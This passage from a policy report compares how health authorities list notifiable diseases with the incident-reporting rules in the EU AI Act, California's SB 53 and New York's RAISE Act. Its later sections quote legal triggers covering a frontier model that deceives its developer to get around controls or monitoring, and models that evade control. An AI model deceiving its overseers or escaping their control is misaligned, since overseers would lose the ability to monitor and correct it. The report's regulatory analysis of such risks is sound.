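About 64% of focal points broke the two-of-four rule at least once, for example by finding that an event met two criteria and then deciding not to notify. This made their answers more accurate. Haustein and colleagues calculated that if every focal point had applied the rule strictly to its own judgements, the median number of non-notifiable events correctly ruled out would have fallen from two out of four to one, with no significant gain in catching the notifiable ones. The experts never broke the rule. The two-of-four threshold therefore seems to work well enough, but officials judge individual criteria to be met too readily and then correct for this with their own judgement.

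Nine invented events are too few to measure accuracy well. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) used 175 real events in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, working backwards from the most recent on a published list of emerging infections from 1940 to 2004. One investigator applied the test strictly, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

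| Evaluation | Events with a clear expert answer | Notifiable events caught | Other events correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO workshop, 2006 (unpublished, cited by Edelstein and colleagues) | 10 | 100% | 55% |
| Haustein and colleagues | 9 | 80% | 50% |
| Edelstein and colleagues | 175 | 96% | 38% |

The test flagged 44 of the 46 important events in Edelstein and colleagues' sample, but also 80 of the 129 unimportant ones, so only just over a third of the events it flagged were important. The investigator's answers matched the experts' view in only half the cases on seriousness and 58% on unusualness, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. The high figure for restrictions may mostly reflect how rarely anyone imposes them. The hindsight judgements used versions of the same four criteria, so the study measures how well officials could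 predict an event's course more than whether these are the right criteria.

Both teams thought over-reporting was acceptable as long as few reports arrived, because missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse than checking a harmless one. AI regulators could not count on receiving few reports. If an AI register used words as broad as "serious" and "unusual", and the reports came from products with hundreds of millions of users, there could easily be more false alarms than the staff could check.

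In practice WHO had the opposite problem, because focal points sent it too little. A 2009 WHO audit, quoted by Haustein and colleagues, found that they were "not yet a major source of early information". A 2012 survey by Anema, Druyts and colleagues, *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, suggests some reasons. It covered 133 focal points. Of those that answered, 95% found Annex 2 always or usually useful and 89% thought 24 hours was a reasonable deadline. But 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO. Asked about talking to WHO early, 28% worried about unnecessary media attention and 18% about unnecessary trade or travel restrictions, though 42% had none of the listed worries.

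The survey also found limited familiarity with the rule outside the focal points, only about 10% of whom rated local officials' awareness of Annex 2 as good or excellent. Anema and colleagues misstate the rule in their own introduction, describing cholera, plague and the other always-assess diseases as automatically notifiable. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* reports the researchers' conclusion that the barriers to notification are probably weak surveillance, poor flow of information and fear of restrictions within countries, rather than the annex itself. That is consistent with Wuhan, where the test gave a clear answer.

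### What happened to the list after 2005

Governments have never added a disease to the always-notify list. MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, is not on it, and neither are Zika, COVID-19 or mpox. Ebola has been on the always-assess list since 2005. WHO has declared international emergencies over Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox, so their absence from the always-notify list did not prevent the strongest response available at the time. National governments were quicker to add Zika, COVID-19 and mpox to their own lists.

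A Hong Kong Hospital Authority page, *List of diseases as specified under the prevailing International Health Regulations*, includes mpox among the diseases for which a single case requires immediate notification to WHO. This is not evidence that the international list changed. The page gives no reason for the entry, and its only reference is a WHO document from June 2007. WHO adopted the name "mpox" in November 2022, so somebody must have edited the page after that. The editor most likely confused Annex 2 with something else, perhaps WHO's requests during the mpox emergency for governments to report their cases, or Hong Kong's own decision in 2022 to make the disease notifiable. The rest of the page is also a loose paraphrase, which counts West Nile fever as a haemorrhagic fever and adds "other epidemic diarrhoeal disease" to cholera.

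Governments made two changes to Annex 2 in 2024. One removed "wild-type" from the polio entry, which now covers polio from any poliovirus. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* refers to this as "broader poliovirus notification requirements". The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can circulate in poorly vaccinated communities and regain the ability to paralyse, and from 2017 such viruses caused more paralysis each year than wild ones. When the new wording took effect, the old entry had not covered most of the paralysis caused by polioviruses for about eight years.

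The other change names clusters of severe respiratory illness with a new or unknown cause, like the one in Wuhan, in the open route. Officials must apply the two-of-four test to any such cluster, so in practice it is treated as if it were on the always-assess list. Japan had proposed going further and adding clusters of severe pneumonia of unknown cause to the always-notify list, along with clusters of other severe infections that might spread between people. Had Japan's entry been in force in 2019, the Wuhan commission's own description of the outbreak would have been enough to require notification, without the two-of-four test.

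Brazil proposed replacing the whole annex with a points system. Officials would answer seventeen questions, score one point for each yes, and notify WHO if the total was high enough. But the draft's bands overlapped, so a score of five meant both watching the event at home and notifying WHO. By a rough count, the Wuhan cluster would have scored about five on 31 December, because many of the questions concern effects that appear later, such as a rise in hospital admissions or harm to health workers. The two-of-four test is clearer for a new threat, because two strong warning signs are enough even if everything else is unknown.

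Several governments also asked for an alert level below a full emergency. The experts who reviewed the proposals for WHO saw some value in the idea but found only limited or mixed evidence that graded alerts improve governments' response. The final amendments instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This evidence is relevant to designing tiers for AI incidents, although it concerns alerts that an authority sends out, not deadlines for the reports it receives.

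### How governments amend the regulations

Any government that is party to the regulations, or the Director-General, can propose an amendment. WHO must circulate the text at least four months before the Assembly that will consider it. Once the Assembly adopts an amendment and the Director-General formally notifies governments, each has ten months to reject it or enter a reservation, which refuses part of it. A government that does neither is treated as having accepted the amendment. The amendment takes effect twelve months after the notification, but a government that declares it needs longer to change its own laws can take up to another year.

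A government can reject the regulations entirely without anyone's approval, but a reservation must be compatible with their purpose. If at least a third of the other governments object to a reservation within three months, the Director-General asks the reserving government to consider withdrawing it, and the Assembly can reject it by majority vote if it is incompatible.

Before amendments that the Assembly adopted in 2022 shortened these periods, governments had 18 months to opt out and an amendment took 24 months to come into force. The United States had proposed changes that year, and governments agreed to consider amendments on the understanding, which WHO recorded, that this would not mean renegotiating the whole instrument.

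The 2024 amendments, which included the new polio entry, took almost three years, and the waiting period accounted for only one of them. The working group first met in November 2022, and the Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. WHO then spent until 19 September checking that the texts in six languages matched, and the amendments took effect exactly a year later. American states, by comparison, consider changes to their national list every year.

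Opting out also means there is no longer one international list. According to WHO, the amendments came into force in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties. Some of the others were on a slower timetable because four governments had rejected the 2022 amendments and kept the old, longer periods. The United States rejected the 2024 package in July 2025, a day before the deadline. A case of vaccine-derived polio is now automatically notifiable in most countries, but officials in the others must still apply the test.

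### Why the list has hardly changed

One explanation is that the open test makes additions unnecessary. The old regulations did not cover new threats such as SARS. Since 2007, a new disease has been notifiable from its first worrying cluster, even before it has a name, as in the Wuhan example. Haustein and colleagues call the breadth of the criteria a major strength for this reason. On this view, the absence of MERS and COVID-19 from the list is not a failure, because the test already covers them.

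The other explanation is that Annex 2 is too hard to amend. The polio entry is the best evidence for this. It was meant to protect the eradication programme, but it no longer covered the main threat to it, vaccine-derived outbreaks. Those outbreaks could still go through the test, but correcting the entry took years. A lack of regular review cannot be the reason this time, because the 2005 regulations require WHO to study periodically how the annex is working. The first studies, in 2009 and 2010, recommended clearer criteria and definitions. WHO could issue more guidance, but only governments could change the text, and they left the four criteria as they were.

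The difficulty of amending the regulations probably explains much of the delay in correcting the polio entry, and the open test explains why the delay did little visible damage. Neither explains why governments chose in 2024 to mention the clusters under the test instead of adding Japan's proposed entry. They had already reopened the regulations by then, and adding one line to the package they were about to adopt would have taken almost no extra time. The most likely reason is that governments prefer to keep some discretion over what they must report, and an always-notify entry removes it.

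An AI authority could avoid some of the delay by keeping its list in a schedule it can revise without new legislation. WHO already has a limited form of this power, since the footnote on case definitions lets it adjust what counts as a case of a listed disease without asking the Assembly. But a faster procedure would not remove the resistance to automatic reporting duties, and AI companies have at least as much reason as governments to prefer a test they apply themselves.

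## How national governments add and remove diseases

National governments change their own lists far more often than they change Annex 2. The Australian Government, for example, amended its list six times between 2020 and 2024. In Australia a panel of experts scores a candidate disease against published criteria, whereas American state officials vote each year on written proposals. Both countries also have a faster procedure for emergencies.

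### Australia's scoring system

Australia's federal health minister can add a disease to the national list if an outbreak of it would be a public health risk. Almost any infection meets that condition, so officials need another way to choose. In 2008 the Communicable Diseases Network Australia (CDNA), an expert committee that advises the country's governments, adopted criteria that drew on CDC's goals for surveillance. CDNA replaced these criteria, which it had never published, in 2014 because they were vague and assessors could apply them in very different ways. The new criteria adapt a Canadian scoring system, and CDNA's *Protocol for making a change to the National Notifiable Diseases List* (2015) sets out the whole procedure.

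Nominations can come from a state or territory health minister, a federal or state chief medical officer, a member of CDNA, one of its expert subcommittees, or a senior committee of health officials. The nominator explains in writing how the disease meets the criteria. CDNA normally agrees to an assessment unless it has a compelling reason to refuse, such as a recent decision against listing that still seems right. Members of the public can't nominate a disease, though CDNA's report template mentions that a letter from the public might prompt an assessment. An AI register should probably let outsiders nominate, because researchers and journalists find many new kinds of incident.

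The assessment panel has at least four members: a chair from CDNA's executive group, a laboratory expert, someone from a public health unit, and a technical writer who prepares the background material and drafts the report. They score the disease on twelve criteria, each worth up to four points, and record a reason for every score. The first nine criteria cover the disease's importance to public health, and the last three cover how practical it is to collect reports.

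Andes virus is a hantavirus that people usually catch from rodents but can occasionally pass to each other. It caused an outbreak on a cruise ship in the Atlantic in 2026. The Australian CDC's *Hantavirus infection reported on cruise ship in the Atlantic* (2026) reports 11 cases and three deaths by 19 May, none of them in Australia. The last column below gives illustrative scores based on these facts, not an official assessment.

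| Criterion | Lowest score | What earns 4 points | Andes virus (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a public health response | 0 | A single case could start an outbreak and needs immediate follow-up | 4 |
| Usefulness to prevention programmes | 0 | WHO aims to eliminate the disease worldwide, or the agent is a security risk | 2 |
| Vaccine preventability | 0 | A national immunisation programme exists | 0 |
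| Importance for Indigenous health | 0 | The disease occurs almost only in Indigenous communities, or is a priority for prevention there | 0 |
| Emerging or re-emerging | 0 | The disease is new and spreading rapidly in Australia | 3 |
| Communicability | 0 | Anyone sharing the same air could catch it | 2 |
| Severity and economic impact | 1 | Between 10% and 100% of patients die | 4 |
| Preventability | 0 | A highly effective and widely accepted measure exists | 1 |
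| Public or political concern | 1 | People would see any case as a crisis | 4 |
| A case is definable | 0 | An acceptable laboratory definition exists | 4 |
| Completeness of data | 1 | Reports would cover most or all cases | 4 |
| Alternative surveillance | 0 | No other system tracks the disease | 4 |
| **Total** | **3** | **48** | **32** |

CDNA recommends against national notification if the total is under 15, asks for further consideration between 15 and 25, and recommends notification at 26 or more. Andes virus clears the top threshold comfortably. (The report template starts the top band at 25, so a disease that scores exactly 25 falls into two bands.)

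A disease loses only 4 of the 48 possible points if nobody can define its cases. Andes virus would still score 28 without a definition. Its data would probably be incomplete as a result, which could remove another three points, but the panel would not have to reject it even at 25. This weighting causes few problems for infections, because a laboratory test can usually establish what counts as a case. AI incidents rarely have an equivalent test, so an AI authority would do better to require a workable definition before adding a type of incident to its register.

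Some of the other weights are also questionable. Severity and public concern both range from one to four points, so widespread alarm can add as much to the total as a death rate above 10%. A harmless disease that is easy to define and count, and that no other system tracks, would score 14, one point short of further consideration.

A vaccine can raise a disease's score under two criteria, vaccine preventability and preventability. This is presumably because a report is more useful if officials can act on it, but it puts new diseases at a disadvantage. Other governments have added diseases that have no remedy. Yap (2026) reports in *Singapore to step up surveillance of three infectious diseases from Oct 31* that the three additions, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Lassa fever and Marburg virus disease, have no approved vaccines or antiviral treatments.

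None of the twelve criteria covers what reporting costs doctors and laboratories or how it affects patients' privacy. New Zealand weighs both, along with the health system's capacity (Ministry of Health, *The Notifiable Disease Selection Framework*, 2026). The Cabinet gives final approval for adding, removing or reclassifying a disease. AI companies would certainly bring up the cost of reporting, so an authority that used scores would need to account for it somewhere.

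### Departing from the score

The Australian panel does not have to follow its own total. CDNA tells members to use their judgement, and gives examples of how the score can mislead:

- AIDS doesn't need a separate entry, because health departments already receive reports of HIV.
- Unspecified flavivirus infections, from the virus family that includes dengue, might score low because they are rare and mild. But reports of them could reveal a new virus.
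- *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, makes many people ill, and officials can rarely follow up individual cases. The counts still indicate whether controls on food producers are working.

The scoring system leaves too much discretion to make the decision automatic. Its main benefit is probably that panel members must explain each judgement under the same twelve headings, so others can more easily see where the members disagree.

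CDNA can then endorse the panel's recommendation, send it back or reject it. An endorsed recommendation goes to the national committee of senior public health officials, the heads of the health departments and then all the health ministers, before lawyers draft the amendment. Renaming a disease or splitting an entry normally skips the panel but still needs the later approvals. A listing has no practical effect unless the states and territories make the disease notifiable under their own laws, because those laws oblige doctors and laboratories to report.

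The protocol still appears to be in use. The Australian CDC's *About the NNDSS*, a page on the national surveillance system, still directed readers to it in March 2026. The published text remains version 1.0, although CDNA planned to review the criteria in 2016 and some of the committees named in the text have since changed. The latest ordinary addition, a seafood-borne infection called *Vibrio parahaemolyticus*, went through roughly the same process. CDNA and two higher committees endorsed it, according to the Australian Government's *National Health Security (National Notifiable Disease List) Amendment Instrument 2024* (2024), but the explanatory statement gives no score for it, so it is unclear how much scoring affected the decision.

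### The American vote

American states agreed on a common list in 1912. They would report five diseases to the Surgeon General immediately by telegraph and ten more every month by letter. In the 1950s, CDC gave state epidemiologists the job of choosing which diseases to list, and the list has grown to about 120 conditions, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System Supporting Statement Section A* (2025).

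The state epidemiologists act through the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE). To propose a change to the list, an epidemiologist working for a government health authority must sponsor a position statement, which CDC staff can co-author. *Overview* (Richardson, Lichtenstein Cone and Ramadugu, 2023) counts more than 740 position statements since the 1980s, including some on general policy.

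Under the ordinary procedure in CSTE's *Position Statements*, authors submit a statement at least 13 weeks before the annual business meeting. Staff and subject experts review it, a committee decides whether it should go to the full membership, and members comment on it online and in webinars. At the annual conference, members vote at least twice on the statement and twice more on any change it makes to the national list. Representatives of the states and territories then take the final vote. Voters consider how severe, common, communicable and preventable the disease is, its impact on the community, and the need for action, but they don't score the disease.

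Because the vote on the list is separate, members can adopt a case definition without making the condition nationally notifiable. CSTE calls this "standardized surveillance". In 2024 it did this for firearm injuries, which were reportable in only four states, and for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection reportable in eight. States that already collect the data can then count cases the same way and share them with CDC if it asks. An AI authority could likewise publish a definition and test it on voluntary reports before requiring anyone to use it.

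After a successful vote, CDC still needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, before it can collect the data. The Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to limit federal demands for information, requires this step. Clearance can come after the new list takes effect. COVID-19 deaths in children became nationally notifiable in January 2026, but McIntyre told the states in March that CDC was still seeking clearance to receive the reports. The clearance process can also change what the reports contain. In its 2025 application, CDC revised or deleted questions, including eleven about mpox, to comply with a presidential order on sex and gender.

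In the last step, each state decides whether to adopt the change. CSTE can recommend adoption but not compel it. The national list gained two conditions in January 2026. Colorado's health board revised its rules that month but, according to the Colorado Medical Society's *Revised disease reporting regulations, webpage, and posters* (2026), added no conditions. Colorado may already have covered the two new national conditions under broader entries.

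Recent revisions have been small. CDC's *2023 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* (2022) announced five new conditions. For 2025, CDC added Rift Valley fever, a viral disease of livestock that can infect people, and removed COVID-19 (Lin, *2025 changes to the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*, 2025). For 2026, it added two conditions and removed one. Across the 2025 and 2026 revisions, members revised the definitions of eleven existing entries and added only three. An AI authority should likewise expect each annual revision to consist mostly of repairs to existing entries.

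### Tiers of urgency

The modern American tiers date from CSTE's *Process statement for Immediately Nationally Notifiable Conditions* (2009), which labelled conditions with a four-hour limit "extremely urgent" and those with a 24-hour limit "urgent", and gave states seven days to report most of the rest. As under Annex 2, the time limit starts only once officials know that a case meets the criteria.

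CDC has seven conditions in its four-hour tier in 2026, but only smallpox and SARS are there in all circumstances. Anthrax is there if officials don't know how the patient caught it, or if the illness is serious. If a worker caught it on the job and is responding to treatment, the state has 24 hours to report it. Several others, like plague, are there only if somebody suspects a deliberate release. Sorting by circumstances could suit AI incidents, since the same kind of failure may be trivial in one product and dangerous in another.

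The tiers also set deadlines for CDC. Under the 2009 statement, an expert at the agency must call the state back within one hour about an extremely urgent case and within four hours about an urgent one. If nobody calls, the state should call again. Officials must not delay a report because some information is missing. They can also use the telephone line for an unlisted event, or for a listed disease in a lower tier, if they think it needs immediate attention. This exception matters for hantavirus pulmonary syndrome, the illness that Andes virus caused on the cruise ship, because it is in the routine tier. A short deadline for AI companies would be hard to justify unless the authority had staff ready to act on the reports.

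Japanese law ranks diseases in five main classes. A disease's class determines what officials can do to control it and how doctors report it. Doctors must report diseases in the first four classes immediately. For most diseases in the fifth, they either have seven days to report or report only if they work at selected clinics. In May 2023 the government moved COVID-19 to the fifth class from a separate category that carried much stronger powers. Doctors stopped reporting every case, and selected clinics began sending weekly counts instead.

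Combining reporting with control powers makes a system simpler, but it also makes every classification more consequential. If an urgent tier for AI incidents automatically brought restrictions on a product, companies would have a strong reason to dispute the tier. The Australian state of Victoria has reporting classes without this link. The Victorian Department of Health (2026) proposed moving rubella into its urgent class to match national guidance, which calls for an immediate response to suspected cases. The change required amending regulations, and the department first asked doctors and health services for comments.

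### Emergency additions

In an emergency, Australia's chief medical officer can add a disease for six months without consulting the state health ministers. At any time of year, CSTE's leaders can adopt an interim position statement that stands until members vote on it at their next meeting. The times below have different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Addition | Starting point | In effect | Time |
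|---|---|---|---|
| Andes virus, St Helena | WHO hears of the outbreak, 2 May 2026 | 9 May 2026 | 7 days |
| Andes virus, England | WHO hears of the outbreak, 2 May 2026 | By 18 May 2026 | At most 16 days |
| Andes virus, Australia | WHO hears of the outbreak, 2 May 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 19 days |
| COVID-19, Australia | WHO declares an emergency, 30 January 2020 | 10 February 2020 | 11 days |
| Mpox, Australia | First Australian cases, 20 May 2022 | 2 June 2022 | 13 days |
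| Zika, United States | WHO declares an emergency, 1 February 2016 | 26 February 2016 (interim statement) | 25 days |
| *Vibrio parahaemolyticus*, Australia (ordinary route) | Minister signs the amendment, 23 September 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 100 days |
| American additions for 2026 (ordinary route) | Deadline for proposals, about March 2025 | 1 January 2026 | About nine months |

The ordinary routes are slower than the table suggests. The 100 days for *Vibrio* exclude the nomination and committee stages, and the nine months for the American additions exclude the time spent writing the proposals.

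Australia's mpox listing was quick mainly because few people had to agree. The acting chief medical officer made the decision, and the explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *National Health Security (National Notifiable Disease List) Amendment Instrument 2022* (2022) names only one committee, CDNA, which endorsed it. (The government's 2024 statement dates the temporary listing to 22 May, possibly the day of the decision.) Canberra's chief health officer was quicker still, and had already made the disease temporarily notifiable in the territory on 27 May, according to the ACT Government (2022). Under Australian law, it was the territory's listing that obliged local doctors to report cases.

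Australia made "human coronavirus with pandemic potential" a notifiable disease on 10 February 2020, the day before WHO named the disease COVID-19. That wording could have covered another dangerous coronavirus, and the government replaced it with the disease's name only in 2025. The first entry for a new kind of AI incident could likewise describe the event in general terms and be narrowed once people understand it.

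The United States took longer to list Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Brazil had confirmed its first infection by May 2015, nine months before CSTE's *Zika Virus Disease and Congenital Zika Virus Infection Interim Case Definition* (2016). In it, CSTE reminded states that CDC still needed federal clearance before it could accept case reports for a newly listed condition. The emergency procedure replaced the members' vote but not the federal clearance. An AI authority that wanted to add incident types quickly would need to shorten every step, including any approval from outside the agency.

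When Andes virus appeared, the amount of work governments had to do depended on what their lists already covered. The governor of St Helena, a British territory in the South Atlantic where the cruise ship had called, signed the St Helena Government's *Notifiable Infectious Diseases (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) four days after WHO heard of the outbreak. In England, hantavirus was already on the list of agents that laboratories report, and ministers added the disease to the list for doctors, according to a parliamentary statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The United States already listed the illness.

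Australia added Andes virus on 12 May to a list under its biosecurity law, which provides powers such as quarantine. On 21 May, the Australian Government's *National Health Security (National Notifiable Disease List) Amendment (Andes virus infection) Instrument* (2026) added it to the reporting list as well. By then the six passengers who had returned to the country were already in quarantine, so the new entry mainly prepared officials for later cases.

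### Removals

The reason CDC's *Data Collection and Reporting* gives for deleting a condition is that surveillance has not proved useful. A disease can be removed without having disappeared. COVID-19 was still circulating widely in 2024 when CSTE voted to take it off the national list, to bring its surveillance into line with that of other established respiratory viruses. From 2025, CDC's system rejected any new COVID-19 case report with an error message.

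Officials then added COVID-19 deaths in children to the list in 2026. This matches how the country handles influenza. Deaths in children and infections with new strains are nationally notifiable, but ordinary cases are not. The officials had therefore mainly narrowed what they counted. If a type of AI incident became too common for individual reports to be worth reading, an authority could similarly keep deaths on the list and ask companies for regular totals of the rest.

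Governments may also remove an entry to tidy the list. The United States removed "dengue-like illness" from its list in 2026 as part of a revision of the dengue definition, and Colorado removed only encephalitis that year. Colorado also stopped requiring doctors to report 18 pathogens but still required laboratories to report them. This reduces the work of reporting and still allows the state to count cases, provided that laboratories see most of them.

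Two removals in two years from a list of about 120 is a rate of less than 1% a year. The list's growth since 1912 suggests that additions have also outnumbered removals over the long run. A plausible reason is that keeping a useless entry wastes a little of many people's time, while officials who remove a disease may have to explain themselves after the next outbreak.

Australian law makes removal even harder, because the minister must first conclude that an outbreak would no longer be a public health risk. Smallpox can't meet that condition no matter how long it has been absent, and it remains on the list, as does SARS. CDNA's panels can reassess a listed disease using the same twelve criteria, but only if someone nominates it.

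An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to keep an entry, without the need for a nomination. Most Australian legislative instruments lapse after ten years, so the government will probably have to reissue its 2018 list around 2028, and ministers could drop entries then. Temporary listings lapse after six months unless the minister acts. Officials may well keep an entry when it expires. When the temporary listings of COVID-19 and mpox ran out, the government made both permanent.

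## Present AI reporting laws, read as lists

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each list events that AI companies must report. These lists are shorter than health ministries' lists of diseases, and most of their entries describe a harm, such as a death, whereas a disease list names the infection that causes the harm. In December 2026, the only reporting duties that clearly apply are the EU's and California's, for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

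These duties are recent. When Wei and Heim checked in July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

### The European Union's four harms

The AI Act calls a reportable event a *serious incident*. According to the definition that Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, an incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

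- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

Article 73 applies this list to *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report to the product safety authority of the country where the incident happened. A business that only uses the system must tell the provider and the authority.

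The provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

The order of the tiers is odd, because a power cut can have a shorter deadline than a death. Under the Act, a disruption counts only if it is irreversible, yet the usual reason for a short deadline is that officials can still limit the damage. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms or is likely to harm people in several member states. It is unclear whether such a breach is reportable by itself or only shortens the deadline for a serious incident.

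Makers of AI medical devices use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. They report other incidents under the EU's older medical-device law, which covers events that led to a death or might have. A near miss with an AI scanner can therefore be reportable, unlike one with an AI hiring system.

### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal, but gives no number of days.

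The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of a disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), 10 days of a death and 15 days of most other serious incidents. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

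The five-day entry is the closest thing in the EU's rules to a named disease, since it is defined by a kind of event instead of a kind of damage. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, so a company could argue that a theft of model weights isn't a serious incident until it leads to one of the four harms.

The Commission has also published a reporting template for these providers. According to act legal, the Commission says that sending a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure companies a little, but the AI Office can investigate a company based on what it reports, and the Commission can fine it. Wei and Heim warned that this arrangement could discourage reporting. Article 73 reports similarly have to serve two purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system and clear accountability for providers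 among its objectives.

### California's four triggers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or have started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning. Developers do not have to report incidents with a dangerous model trained with less computing power, although the state encourages them to.

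The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

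The deception entry excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition does not specify how much harm must happen before the risk has "materialized", but the natural reading is that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply.

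Law firms' summaries of this list disagree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives three triggers and leaves out deception. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) words the clause on stolen weights slightly differently from the reporting rule. The summaries probably differ because SB 53 defines the term twice. The second definition, in the whistleblower section, covers theft of weights that results in "death, bodily injury, or damage to, or loss of, property".

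Almost any theft of weights might qualify under the wider wording, because a company could easily count stolen weights as lost property. But that definition only helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, not what a developer must report. Under the reporting rule, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to tell the state under that entry until somebody was hurt.

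The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services could learn of the most urgent incidents two weeks after the police do.

The report gives only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of the incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only developers' reports. The law sets no deadline for that review, whereas CDC has one for responding to urgent disease reports.

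Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to *large* developers, whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face that penalty.

### New York's shorter deadline

The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's list of what counts as a critical safety incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

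New York's deadlines are stricter than California's. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, developers have 72 hours to report after determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident has occurred, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts the reasonable-belief standard with California's law, where the duty arises only once an incident has definitely taken place. New York's wording resembles a disease-reporting rule that covers suspected cases. It gives a company less reason to prolong its investigation, because the time limit can start before the company is sure. According to IRMI, the report must contain the same four items as in California.

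### The entries side by side

| Law | Event | Deadline | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| EU, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | Yes |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |
| EU, Article 73 | Breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | The breach must have happened, but nobody need be injured |
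| EU, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Any serious incident | Without undue delay | As under Article 73 |
| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Open to argument |
| California, SB 53 | Access to, modification of or theft of weights | 15 days | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| California, SB 53 | A catastrophic risk materializes | 15 days | Yes |
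| California, SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | 15 days | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| California, SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days | No, but it must show increased catastrophic risk |
| California, SB 53 | Any of its four events, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Only if the event itself requires it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | As in California |

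Only California's deception entry, among those in the three statutes, clearly covers a danger before anyone is harmed or any right is infringed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither the EU's definition nor the OECD's includes near misses.

The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks for the same reason. It applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, and three of California's four triggers require harm. Suppose a developer found that a criminal group had stolen a model's weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day. This is exactly the sort of imminent danger that an urgent tier is for, but under the weights entry the theft would become reportable only after the attack had injured someone. (Other laws might still require the developer to call the police.)

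Health officials require a report of a single smallpox case because many more may soon follow. Gomez and colleagues would likewise require a report of stolen weights even if no harm has occurred. California lists much the same kinds of event but adds a requirement of harm, which removes most of their value as a warning.

There is a reasonable case for requiring harm. Companies can usually tell whether somebody has died, so they would find it harder to claim that they misunderstood the rule. The requirement also keeps the number of reports small, because "loss of control" without an injury could cover many minor malfunctions. But a law could reduce the number of reports by defining the event more tightly instead, as disease lists do.

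### What applies in December 2026

California's list is in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026 and that it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

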